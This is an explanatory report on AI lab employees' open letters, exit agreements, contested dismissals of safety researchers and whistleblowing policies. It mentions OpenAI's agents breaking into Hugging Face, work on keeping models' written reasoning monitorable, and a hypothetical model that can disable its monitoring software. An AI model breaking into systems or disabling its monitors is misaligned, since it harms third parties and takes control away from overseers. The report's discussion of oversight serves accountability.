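In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its bans on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. More than 200 employees of Google and OpenAI signed "We Will Not Be Divided", a letter supporting the bans, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The letter alleged that officials were trying to get each company to give in by making it fear that the other would. This tactic could work only while nobody knew where the others stood, which a public list of names was meant to show. The signers asked the leaders of both companies to refuse the same demands.

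TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that the list of signatories kept growing after the Pentagon named Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Despite the letter, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within about a day of Axios' report. Altman said the contract respected the same two limits, but critics doubted that its wording would hold the government to them.

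In March more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, signed an amicus brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the designation. They signed in a personal capacity, defending a competitor against a customer that their own employers wanted to keep. Commercial self-interest does not easily explain this, although any AI company might fear becoming the next target.

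### Pacing the Frontier

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The signers asked the US government to support international work on the technical tools and governance needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." They were worried specifically about AI that does AI research, not about all new AI products. They wrote that people "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, and that neither companies nor countries dare to slow down alone. They did not say who would decide when to use the tools or what would justify using them.

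The request also included a clause about building on existing work to monitor new models. thezvi reads this clause as a pitch to the White House. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting some models with few published rules. Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another. The government could already hold back an American product, but it had no agreed way to slow research inside every company at once.

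#### Who signed

The first day's list had 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The total was 1,224 a day later and 1,293 on the morning of 30 July, as Notebookcheck reported. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gives a total of 1,324 by 2 August. About 86% of these people had signed by the end of the first day, which suggests that the organisers had collected many of the names before publication.

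Dario Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders signed. So did Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead research at OpenAI; Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg; and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. thezvi found xAI conspicuously absent.

Estimates of the share of staff who signed vary widely. The researcher Andrew Trask, whom thezvi quotes, divided the signatures on the first evening by the number of employees listed on LinkedIn and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind. Huxiu put Anthropic's share at about a quarter, which would mean a staff of little more than 2,000. LinkedIn's totals may include people who have left, and Trask compared signers from all of Google with the staff of DeepMind alone. He used a staff of 10,473 for OpenAI, well above the 6,000 assumed earlier in this report, but even with his figure the share of OpenAI employees who signed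 grew about elevenfold from 2024 to 2026. By all these estimates, most employees at each company did not sign.

The signers wanted different things. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. His colleague Vie McCoy opposed a stop and promised to fight any pause that threatened to become permanent. Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI plan before he joined OpenAI, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that the signers he had talked to did not want a pause. The 1,324 signatures are good evidence that many insiders want the option to slow down, but they don't show how many would use it.

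OpenAI endorsed the request, saying the need would arise "at some point in the future" and that it hoped to work on the tools with other laboratories and the open-source community. Anthropic linked its support to its own research on AI systems that improve themselves. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, according to a CNN report carried by the North Carolina station ABC11.

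Some politicians reacted quickly. On 4 August Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, backed the signers in a press release, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). A month later, in a statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI laws asked the companies themselves to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at Thinking Machines, had also written beside his signature that he wanted laboratories to start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved. Competition law is one difficulty, because it can forbid rivals to agree on how fast they will develop products, a problem Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned when he signed.

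#### Objections from both sides

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published the best-known dissent on the same day. In *The AI Future Is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg (2026) was surprised that people who develop AI talk so much about doom, and asked why anyone who believed it would rush to build that future. He thought it dangerous to believe that the only safe path was "an extreme concentration of power" (quoted in Fox Business, *Zuckerberg predicts more jobs and entrepreneurship if superintelligence is widely distributed*). He believed people stay safest when everyone has powerful tools and no single institution controls them.

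The July signers had not proposed to restrict AI to a few institutions, so this only partly answers them. But somebody would have to operate the tools they wanted, and whoever could slow every frontier company would hold a great deal of power. The signers also had a reply to his question about why they build something they fear: each company expects its rivals to continue if it stops.

Zuckerberg argued more directly in an essay on 10 August that delaying American models by even a month could add "significant risk to American leadership", according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). This would be a strong objection to slowing the United States alone. It is weaker against an international agreement, because foreign companies would have to slow down too, if anyone could verify that they had. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026), Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed, thought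 verification would be very difficult but worth attempting. He added that the leading Chinese companies publish their models, so outsiders would notice if they stopped. But a company that stopped publishing could still be training models in secret.

The government might also ignore its petitioners. A reader of thezvi commented that employees' letters work when they pressure the employees' own managers, and that the United States was unlikely to hand control of an important military technology to an international body. He compared the signers to the physicists who opposed nuclear weapons. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues on the atomic bomb project petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb against Japan without first offering terms of surrender, but Truman did not see the petition before the United States dropped the bombs.

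Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies loss of control, criticised the request for saying too little. Its opening sentence called a better future "not guaranteed", and he remarked that engineers would not talk that way about a bridge that might collapse. He thought "emerging risks" was deliberately ambiguous, since a reader could take it to mean models that break into websites while a signer could mean machines that replace humanity. He would have asked for the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". thezvi also preferred that wording, but thought the word "stop" would have deterred many signers.

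#### Compared with the pause letter of 2023

Most of the famous signers of the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter worked outside the leading laboratories. A few insiders signed, including the DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna, who signed again in 2026. The letter demanded an immediate stop, but Meta's chief technology officer said the company would not pause its research, according to Fox Business' *Facebook chief Zuckerberg consumed by race to launch AI*.

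In 2026 insiders asked a government to make a future slowdown possible. This avoided the most practical objection to the earlier pause letter, that a company which paused alone would lose ground to those that did not. Companies could also endorse the request much more easily, because nobody had to change any plans. The pause letter, reproduced in thezvi's *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, had insisted that decisions about powerful AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Several of those leaders signed the 2026 statement, which made the question of who should decide harder to ignore.

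### Do such letters help to shut out competitors?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains so much influence over its regulation that the rules put private interests ahead of public ones. Wei, Ezell and colleagues warn in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* that capture could undermine the safety and fairness of AI, among other goals. Most people who cite regulatory capture as an objection to letters about AI risk have a narrower complaint, that large companies want rules their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

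In 2023, the investor Bill Gurley argued that leading AI companies were telling the government bad things about open-source models because these were their biggest threat, Fortune (2023) reported. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz republished on its website a Wall Street Journal opinion article arguing that the true purpose of AI regulation is to suppress open-source innovation and deter start-ups. Investors in start-ups have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but this does not make it false.

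The mechanism is real, because a small company often has to spend as much as a large one to comply with a rule. If testing and reports cost $50 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue and 25% for one with $200 million. Scott makes the same point about universities and small developers, although he accepts that the signers may be sincere and that coordinated restraint may be necessary.

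The timing of *Pacing the Frontier* added to the suspicion. Four days earlier, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others had published a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. On 27 July Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on the chips and methods that help China build such models, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had just risen to the top of the rankings, and Huxiu quotes an online commenter who asked whether the American companies wanted to change the rules because they were about to lose. But the two camps were less separate than this suspicion implies. OpenAI backed both letters, and many Google and Meta employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* although their employers had supported the open-weights letter.

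The table sets parts of the July request beside the interests of the signers and the arguments of those who disagreed.

| Request | How it could serve the signers or their employers | Opponents' arguments |
|---|---|---|
| An option to buy time, with no date or trigger | They look responsible and commit themselves to nothing yet | Soares wanted an option to stop. Zuckerberg thinks delay helps foreign rivals |
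| Support from the US government | Predictable rules could replace sudden suspensions, and companies would advise on them | Scott objects that those who create the risks would help to write the rules |
| An international effort | No company would have to fall behind a foreign rival | Critics whom The AI Daily Brief summarises call this naive about China |
| Tools to pace automated AI research | Costly tests could keep new competitors out | Scott warns that universities and small developers could not afford them |

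O'Callahan answered the charge of capture by saying that everyone he knew who had signed was sincere. They probably were, but a rule's effect on competition does not depend on the motives of the people who asked for it. Zuckerberg had his own interest, since Meta was about to release open-weight models again and free models can lower the prices that OpenAI and Anthropic charge, but that does not refute him either.

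Whether pacing would protect the leading companies depends on how a government did it. For example, the leader's models might score 100 on some scale of ability and a challenger's 80. If nobody may go above 110 until safety research catches up, the challenger can also reach 110, and the leader loses its advantage. If every company may improve by at most 10% a year, the challenger stays a fifth behind for as long as the limit lasts, even if it could otherwise have overtaken the leader. A licence that only established companies can obtain would exclude the challenger. The July signers did not specify any of these methods, so their text allows for regulatory capture, though they did not ask for it.

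The earlier letters suggest that employees don't simply sign what benefits their employers. Google's staff asked the company to give up a contract, and the 2024 signers asked for the right to criticise the companies that had employed them. SB 1047 is the closest to a direct test, because it would have regulated the largest developers and exempted anyone whose models cost less than $100 million to train. Companies that mainly wanted regulation to burden their smaller rivals would have had little reason to support the bill, and OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. More than a hundred current and former employees of frontier companies still asked the governor to sign it.

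## What discourages employees from speaking

On the first day of *Pacing the Frontier*, about a quarter of the signers withheld their names, although OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the text. Employees have more to fear when their company does not endorse their criticism. Contracts limit what they may say, and they may lose shares, a job or the right to stay in the country if they speak. Some also keep quiet out of loyalty, without any threat.

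### Confidentiality duties

Employees usually promise confidentiality when they join a company, before they know anything worth disclosing, and the promise still binds them after they leave. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, he refused to sign anything new. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, he wrote that he was "still not completely free to speak" because of what he had signed on joining. A person in that position may call the company reckless but may not reveal, for example, that it cut a safety test from three weeks to four days.

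Employees often cannot tell exactly what their duty of confidentiality covers. They face the consequences if they guess wrong, so cautious people stay silent even about things they could lawfully discuss.

Companies can also decide which research their staff publish. In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on people who tried to publish work about the risks of human-level AI. He said the communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what could be published. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune. A company has good reason to review papers before publication, because they might reveal a training method or a way around a safeguard. But it is harder to justify giving that decision to people whose job is to protect the company's reputation.

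### OpenAI's exit agreements

People who leave a company normally lose the shares they have not yet earned, as Jacob Coxon did at Anthropic. OpenAI's exit terms also threatened vested equity, which employees had already earned. AIWI traces the practice to 2017.

1. OpenAI paid employees partly in units that entitled them to a share of its future profits. The units vested over several years.
2. When employees left, OpenAI sent them a release to sign. They gave up legal claims against the company, promised never to criticise it, and agreed not to reveal that the agreement existed.
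3. Leavers who did not sign within 60 days stood to lose their units, including the vested ones. Some had only seven days to sign the release itself, Vox reported.
4. Leavers who signed and later broke the terms could also lose their units. OpenAI could separately exclude former employees from the occasional sales in which staff exchanged units for cash. Because the public could not buy OpenAI's shares, exclusion could leave someone with a fortune they were unable to spend.

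AIWI notes that the non-disparagement terms may not have been legally valid. They could still deter people, because few departing employees would risk most of their savings on a lawsuit to find out. The secrecy term also stopped people who had signed from warning those who left later, and outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was silent because they were satisfied or because they had signed. The lack of complaints from people who left OpenAI before May 2024 is therefore poor evidence that they were satisfied.

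#### The price of refusing

News outlets estimated Kokotajlo's vested equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. He said it was about 85% of his family's net worth. At the lower estimate, losing it would have left the family with about $300,000. If they saved $100,000 a year, they would have needed 17 years to replace the equity, ignoring investment returns.

Kokotajlo expected to lose the equity, but another leaver might have doubted that OpenAI would carry out the threat. For someone with the same wealth who put the chance at one in two, the average loss would be $850,000. The threat would probably be worse than a sure loss of that amount, because losing most of one's savings is worse than losing the same sum from a large fortune. Economists often allow for this by assuming that each halving of wealth is equally bad. Even odds of ending up with $2 million or $300,000 are then worth the same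 as having √(2,000,000 × 300,000), or about $775,000, for certain, which makes the threat as bad as a sure loss of about $1.2 million. For someone with another $20 million in the bank, the equivalent sure loss would be only about $870,000. A threat to vested equity is therefore worst for employees who have little other wealth.

In return for this risk, Kokotajlo kept only the right to criticise OpenAI later. He wrote that he was not yet sure what he wanted to say and was "a bit scared of media attention".

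#### What came out in May 2024

On 11 May 2024 Kokotajlo confirmed in a comment on the discussion site LessWrong that he had refused to sign and had given up the equity. Kelsey Piper of Vox published an investigation of the exit agreements on 17 May. Piper later said that OpenAI had contacted Kokotajlo within three hours.

Sam Altman posted the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not. He apologised for the provision and said he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents that contained clawback terms and his signature. The signature makes his explanation harder to accept, though it does not prove that he knew, because executives sign many papers they have not read closely.

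OpenAI then sent current and former staff a memo confirming that departing employees would keep their vested units whether or not they had signed. The company dropped non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released former employees from their existing promises not to criticise it, except where the promise was mutual. In June OpenAI told former employees that they could take part in unit sales on the same terms as current staff.

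Kokotajlo thus kept his equity. If OpenAI's account is right, making the threat had never hurt the company, because almost everyone had signed. According to a LessWrong post cited by AIWI, more than 500 people may have signed. Only five people have disclosed that OpenAI released them. The others may have nothing to say, or may have had mutual agreements.

#### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

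In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. An SEC rule forbids companies to impede anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. A contract can therefore break the rule even if it never stops anyone from reporting.

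The whistleblowers' letter, which The Washington Post obtained, alleged that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to waive the payments the law offers successful whistleblowers. It also alleged that their ban on criticism made no exception for reports to the SEC. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such reports, and that it had already changed its exit process.

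Five senators wrote to Altman that month, asking him to confirm that OpenAI had removed any terms that could penalise employees who raise concerns. The SEC has not announced any action on the complaint, so the public does not know whether the agency thought the agreements broke the law.

#### Anthropic's agreements

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms. When people began discussing this on LessWrong in July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the company had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June. He said that anyone who had signed them was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

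The terms appeared in Anthropic's standard severance agreements. Severance is extra money offered to someone who is leaving, so refusing it means giving up less than forfeiting shares already earned. But people who need the money may still sign, and the public then loses their criticism just as it would if they had signed to keep their shares. It is also somewhat unclear whether Anthropic's promise covers criticism unrelated to safety, such as a complaint that managers mistreat staff.

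The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of January 2026 graded companies on whether they had publicly stated that such agreements cannot prevent whistleblowing about safety. Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, and OpenAI and Google each got 7. Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies scored 0 because they had disclosed no such protection. Employees at these companies have no public promise to cite if their employer tries to silence them, though a score of 0 does not mean that it does.

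### Visas, careers and loyalty

A foreign engineer in the United States on an H-1B, a common visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. An application for permanent residence may also depend on the employer, and losing the job can affect a spouse's right to work or a child's schooling. These risks can affect an employee's decision to speak even if no manager mentions them.

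Career risk is harder to judge. Seven people signed the "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024 by name, and AIWI has followed what happened to them. Neel Nanda still works at Google DeepMind, where he leads a research team. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler work at Anthropic, while Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton run non-profit research organisations. Carroll Wainwright has a technical job at an organisation he has not named, and Ramana Kumar still leads an open-source project.

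These careers suggest that a well-known researcher can sign a critical letter without ending their career. They are much weaker evidence of the prospects of a recruiter, a contractor or a junior engineer, whom rival companies are not competing to hire. The other six signers stayed anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, so the people with the most to lose apparently did not want to risk being named.

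Loyalty to colleagues can keep people quiet because a public complaint may expose friends to an investigation or reduce the value of their shares. Loyalty to the mission can have the same effect when an employee believes that their company is more likely than its rivals to develop AI safely, and that embarrassing it would help a less careful rival. Some also expect to do more good by keeping their influence inside the company, as Gladstone AI's interviewees did in 2024. These can be sound reasons, but they would also excuse silence when the company is behaving badly, and an employee who shares its goals may find it hard to tell when that is happening.

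### Contested dismissals

Dismissal removes a critic's access to models, documents and meetings, and usually stops further shares from vesting. It can also frighten colleagues. If they don't know which action led to the dismissal, they may avoid everything the critic did, including things the company permits.

In each of the following cases, the company said it had enforced its rules or accepted a resignation, but at least one of the people involved linked their departure to something they had said.

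#### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

Gebru and Mitchell led Google's ethical AI team together and co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots". In November 2020 managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. She asked who had reviewed the paper and how, and wrote that she would agree a date to leave if Google would not meet her conditions. She also emailed an internal group to criticise Google's treatment of women and minorities.

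In December Google told Gebru that it was accepting her resignation immediately because parts of her email were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI division, wrote that the team had submitted the paper for internal review only a day before the deadline, though reviewers needed two weeks. He also wrote that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased.

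Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher, replied publicly that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. If his experience was typical, Google held Gebru to an unusual standard. More than 2,600 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Sundar Pichai apologised that her departure had led some staff to question their place at the company, but did not say ending her employment had been wrong.

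Mitchell then searched her work email for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru, according to press reports. Google locked her account in January 2021 and dismissed her in February, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by removing confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing. Both accounts may be true, since someone can copy files against the rules to document discrimination. In that case, Google would have had a motive to enforce its rules strictly.

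#### Leopold Aschenbrenner

In April 2024, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI had dismissed Aschenbrenner, who worked on its superalignment team, and the researcher Pavel Izmailov. Their source did not make clear what the two were accused of leaking. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* linked the dismissals to an internal power struggle, because Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in the attempt to remove Altman.

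Aschenbrenner gave his account in a podcast interview that June. In 2023 he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets. After a security incident he sent the memo to members of the board, and the company gave him a formal warning. The alleged leak was a document about preparing for advanced AI, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comments. He said he had removed sensitive details first and that sharing documents this way was normal at OpenAI. He also said the company had told him the security memo was a major reason it dismissed him rather than warning him again.

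OpenAI said the concerns he raised had not led to his departure, and it disputed his description of its security. If the company told him that the memo had counted against him, this would be strong evidence of retaliation, but his account is the only public evidence of that conversation. He did not deny sharing the document, and the dispute is about whether others did the same without punishment.

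#### Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Korbak, Balesni and Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which Balesni had also worked on. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and had coined the term "pacing". OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

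A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to OpenAI's safety committees in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Their letter and posts on X give a separate account for each of the three.

Korbak said managers told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The three said that no company had done an investigation like it before, that OpenAI was still writing its policies during the work, and that Korbak had tried to follow the policies as they stood.

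Balesni was working on commitments between companies to keep their models monitorable. Developers monitor a model partly by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and some new designs would make that harder. He said he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, kept his managers informed, and understood that senior people supported the work.

Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. The company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting. She said she later asked the IT department to remove her access, but it failed to do so. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

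All three denied being the source of an article of 1 September in *The Information* about less monitorable designs in OpenAI's newest models.

OpenAI responded on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). According to AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), the company said the investigation had uncovered "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had disclosed, and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. In its statement, OpenAI also praised the three for their willingness to challenge ideas.

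Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), a blog summary of other outlets' reporting, adds that OpenAI did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the three had broken. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group. This suggests contact with an evaluator was at least part of the case, which fits Korbak's account. It also suggests OpenAI had other evidence, which it has not published.

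On the day the news broke, before the details were clear, Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) quoted a campaigner who accused Altman of getting rid of "the very people hired to keep us safe". The word "whistleblower" does not quite fit the researchers' own account. They say they leaked nothing and shared information only as part of their jobs, which would mean OpenAI punished them for ordinary work. Balesni wrote that he believed the company had fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests. All three had posted in September about safety concerns or the need to pace AI development, but so had many colleagues who kept their jobs.

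Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that the episode shows that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. METR's report is a partial exception, but OpenAI chose to let the investigators in and has now dismissed the employee who dealt with them.

By the end of October, twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on OpenAI's models until independent oversight existed, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*.

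The three researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR or to limit what outside evaluators could see. The work with METR continues. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named it as one of four groups that would assess the company's models on site, along with Goodfire, Transluce and Apollo Research, which Balesni had helped to start. But Altman had promised "employee level" access in September, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Nothing published so far connects those limits with the dismissals.

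### The employers' case for secrecy

Frontier companies hold information that others could use to do harm. A full account of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face would help anyone who wanted to repeat the attack. Spies or criminals who stole a model's weights could run it without its safeguards. An employee who releases a document to expose one danger may not recognise what else an expert attacker could learn from it.

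Companies also spend billions of dollars on training methods that a competitor could copy from a few pages of notes. American law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company that ignores small leaks may therefore find it harder to sue over a large one, so its lawyers have reason to insist on strict rules even when a disclosure seems harmless.

Internal debate needs some privacy as well. People are less likely to write "I think this model is dangerous" in a memo if they expect to read it in a newspaper. Chan reported that OpenAI, in its statement on X about the October dismissals, said its work depended on "a high degree of trust". An executive who receives a confidential complaint by email also has good reason to keep the inbox private.

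The dismissed researchers accept much of this. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the article in *The Information* had undermined their work on limits between companies. The leak alerted the public to a safety problem, but it may also have made the problem harder to solve. Aschenbrenner wanted OpenAI to guard its secrets more closely.

These arguments support rules about particular kinds of information, such as model weights, unpatched security flaws and other people's personal data. They do not support a lifelong ban on criticism, because a confidentiality agreement would already protect any secret that such a ban protects. They also do not explain why OpenAI forbade departing employees to mention that the exit agreement existed. The trust needed for internal debate also depends on employees believing that they can disagree and keep their jobs.

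### How to tell retaliation from a fair rule

An employer can use a real violation as a pretext for dismissing a critic, so proof that an employee broke a rule does not exclude retaliation. A useful test is whether the company would have dismissed someone who did the same thing but had never criticised it.

The best evidence would come from comparing critics with other employees who did the same thing. In an invented example, a company finds that 40 people shared internal drafts with outsiders. Ten of them had criticised its safety practices, and it dismissed three of those ten and one of the other 30. If the company had picked four of the 40 at random, at least three would have been critics only about 4% of the time. Even this pattern would not be conclusive, because the critics might have shared more sensitive drafts. Safety researchers also work with outside evaluators more than most staff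 do, which gives them more opportunities to break the rules on sharing information.

An investigation that began before the employee's complaint is less suspicious than one that began the day after. A company also strengthens its case if it wrote the rule down beforehand, told staff about it, and always gives the same reason for the dismissal. Skipping a warning that it normally gives weakens its case.

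| Dismissal or departure | What the company cited | Records that would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Gebru | Her email to colleagues; a late and incomplete paper | How reviewers treated other late papers, and how Google treated other managers' angry emails |
| Mitchell | Removal of confidential files and private data | What happened to employees who copied similar files for other reasons |
| Aschenbrenner | Leaking | The document he shared, and documents that colleagues shared with outsiders |
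| Korbak | Mishandling sensitive information | OpenAI's written policy during the investigation, and his messages to METR |
| Balesni | Mishandling sensitive information | The documents he shared, and his managers' replies when he told them |
| Wang | Mishandling sensitive information | Her requests to the IT department, and the log of which emails she opened |

The companies hold nearly all of these records and have some legitimate reasons not to publish them, including the privacy of other staff. But OpenAI could let a reviewer whom both sides accept read the files in confidence, much as it let METR read its agents' transcripts. Wang's case might be the easiest to check, since a request to an IT department is normally dated.

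## Official channels: company reporting policies and whistleblower law

Employees can also warn about a danger through the channels that their company and the law provide, without resigning, signing a petition or leaking documents. Most whistleblowers seem to report to their employer first. According to *Call on AI Companies*, three-quarters of the people who received awards from the SEC's whistleblower programme had first raised the problem inside their organisation. The SEC makes these awards only when the information leads to a successful case, so the figure may not hold for people with weaker evidence.

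### How a concern moves through OpenAI

OpenAI first published its internal reporting policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. The revised Raising Concerns Policy of January 2026 defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that the company's technology "could pose a risk of harm to our customers, third parties or society" (OpenAI, 2026). Examples include unsafe model behaviour, weak protection against misuse, and failure to follow the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A concern can qualify even if no law has been broken, and there is no minimum level of harm. The definition covers more than any American AI whistleblower law passed or proposed so far.

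Suppose an engineer discovers that a model close to release can sometimes disable the software that monitors it, and that the launch team has decided to go ahead anyway.

The engineer would normally start with a manager or the launch team, because OpenAI prefers to settle safety concerns through ordinary discussion. It requires managers to take concerns seriously and pass them on promptly, and it forbids retaliation, including dismissal, demotion and subtler treatment such as isolating a critic. But "honest feedback or performance management" does not count as retaliation, so an engineer who gets a bad review after complaining may have trouble showing that the two are connected. The concern can easily stall with a manager who is also responsible for meeting the launch date.

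The engineer can instead use the Integrity Line, a hotline that has taken anonymous reports since April 2024. OpenAI's Compliance team runs it and can exchange messages with people who report without learning who they are. The company says it cannot use metadata to identify them. But if only three people have seen a test result, a report about it narrows the possible sources to those three. Compliance also has to consult technical experts, who may include the people who approved the release.

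Compliance then decides whether to take the matter to senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board. The policy gives employees no direct route to the committee. Compliance checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, not whether the decision is correct. If senior executives knew about the monitoring failure and accepted the risk, Compliance could close the case even though the engineer had described the danger accurately.

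This arrangement makes some sense, because compliance staff are poorly placed to overrule researchers on a disputed technical question, and one anonymous objection should not automatically stop a launch. But OpenAI also promises less to people who report safety concerns than to those who report misconduct. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days, assigns an investigator and normally gives an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, it says only that Compliance will follow up and announce when the review ends, and it does not consider the review a formal investigation.

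An engineer at OpenAI may go to an outside authority at any time without telling the company. In its policy, OpenAI mentions Congress, the SEC and the California attorney general's hotline, and promises protection from retaliation for reports made in good faith. But the authority may have no power to act if the company has broken no law.

OpenAI treats leaks to the press as misconduct. When it announced the revised policy, OpenAI (2026) wrote that confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former staff from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. According to AIWI, the company also built a tool to trace leaks, which used internal Slack messages and email to work out which employees had access to the leaked information.

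AIWI cautions that OpenAI's promise not to retaliate may not be legally binding, and that it is unclear how independent the process is from executives and the legal department. It advises employees to consult their own lawyer before escalating a serious concern. The October 2026 dismissals show another limit to employees' protection. OpenAI lists mishandling restricted data as misconduct, so an employee whose concern qualifies for protection can still lose their job over how they shared the evidence.

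### Other companies' policies

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) found that Anthropic had no public whistleblowing policy, though the company had described its internal rules in a survey and planned to publish more. Anthropic published a policy the following month. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) called it partial because it covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for testing and protecting increasingly capable models. Staff can raise other concerns internally, but the published policy offers little help to an employee who thinks a model is dangerous even though Anthropic has followed its scaling policy.

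Anthropic's staff have had a clearer route to the board than OpenAI's staff have. By default, reports of breaches went to the executive in charge of the scaling policy, but employees who distrusted that person could go to the board instead. At one point the board's contact was Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, which would have been awkward for anyone with a complaint about him.

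Google, Microsoft and Meta publish general codes of conduct in which they ask staff to report wrongdoing and forbid retaliation. Google's code also covers Google DeepMind. These codes were written as much for fraud, harassment and bribery as for dangerous technology, and they are less clear about what happens to a complaint that a lawful product is unsafe. As of January 2026, AIWI considered OpenAI the only major AI company to have published its full whistleblowing policy.

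Independent ratings are little help in judging how well any of these systems work. The Future of Life Institute scored companies on their public assurances about non-disparagement and confidentiality agreements, putting Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and Google and giving Meta zero. AIWI rates only how open companies are about their policies and the outcomes of reports, so a company could earn a high mark for publishing a policy that protects employees poorly.

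The rules that employees are supposed to enforce are often vague too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria and found a median score of 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34%. Many companies used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important decisions, including when to pause development. Such wording makes it hard for an employee to prove that a company broke a commitment.

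### Shane Jones and Microsoft's image generator

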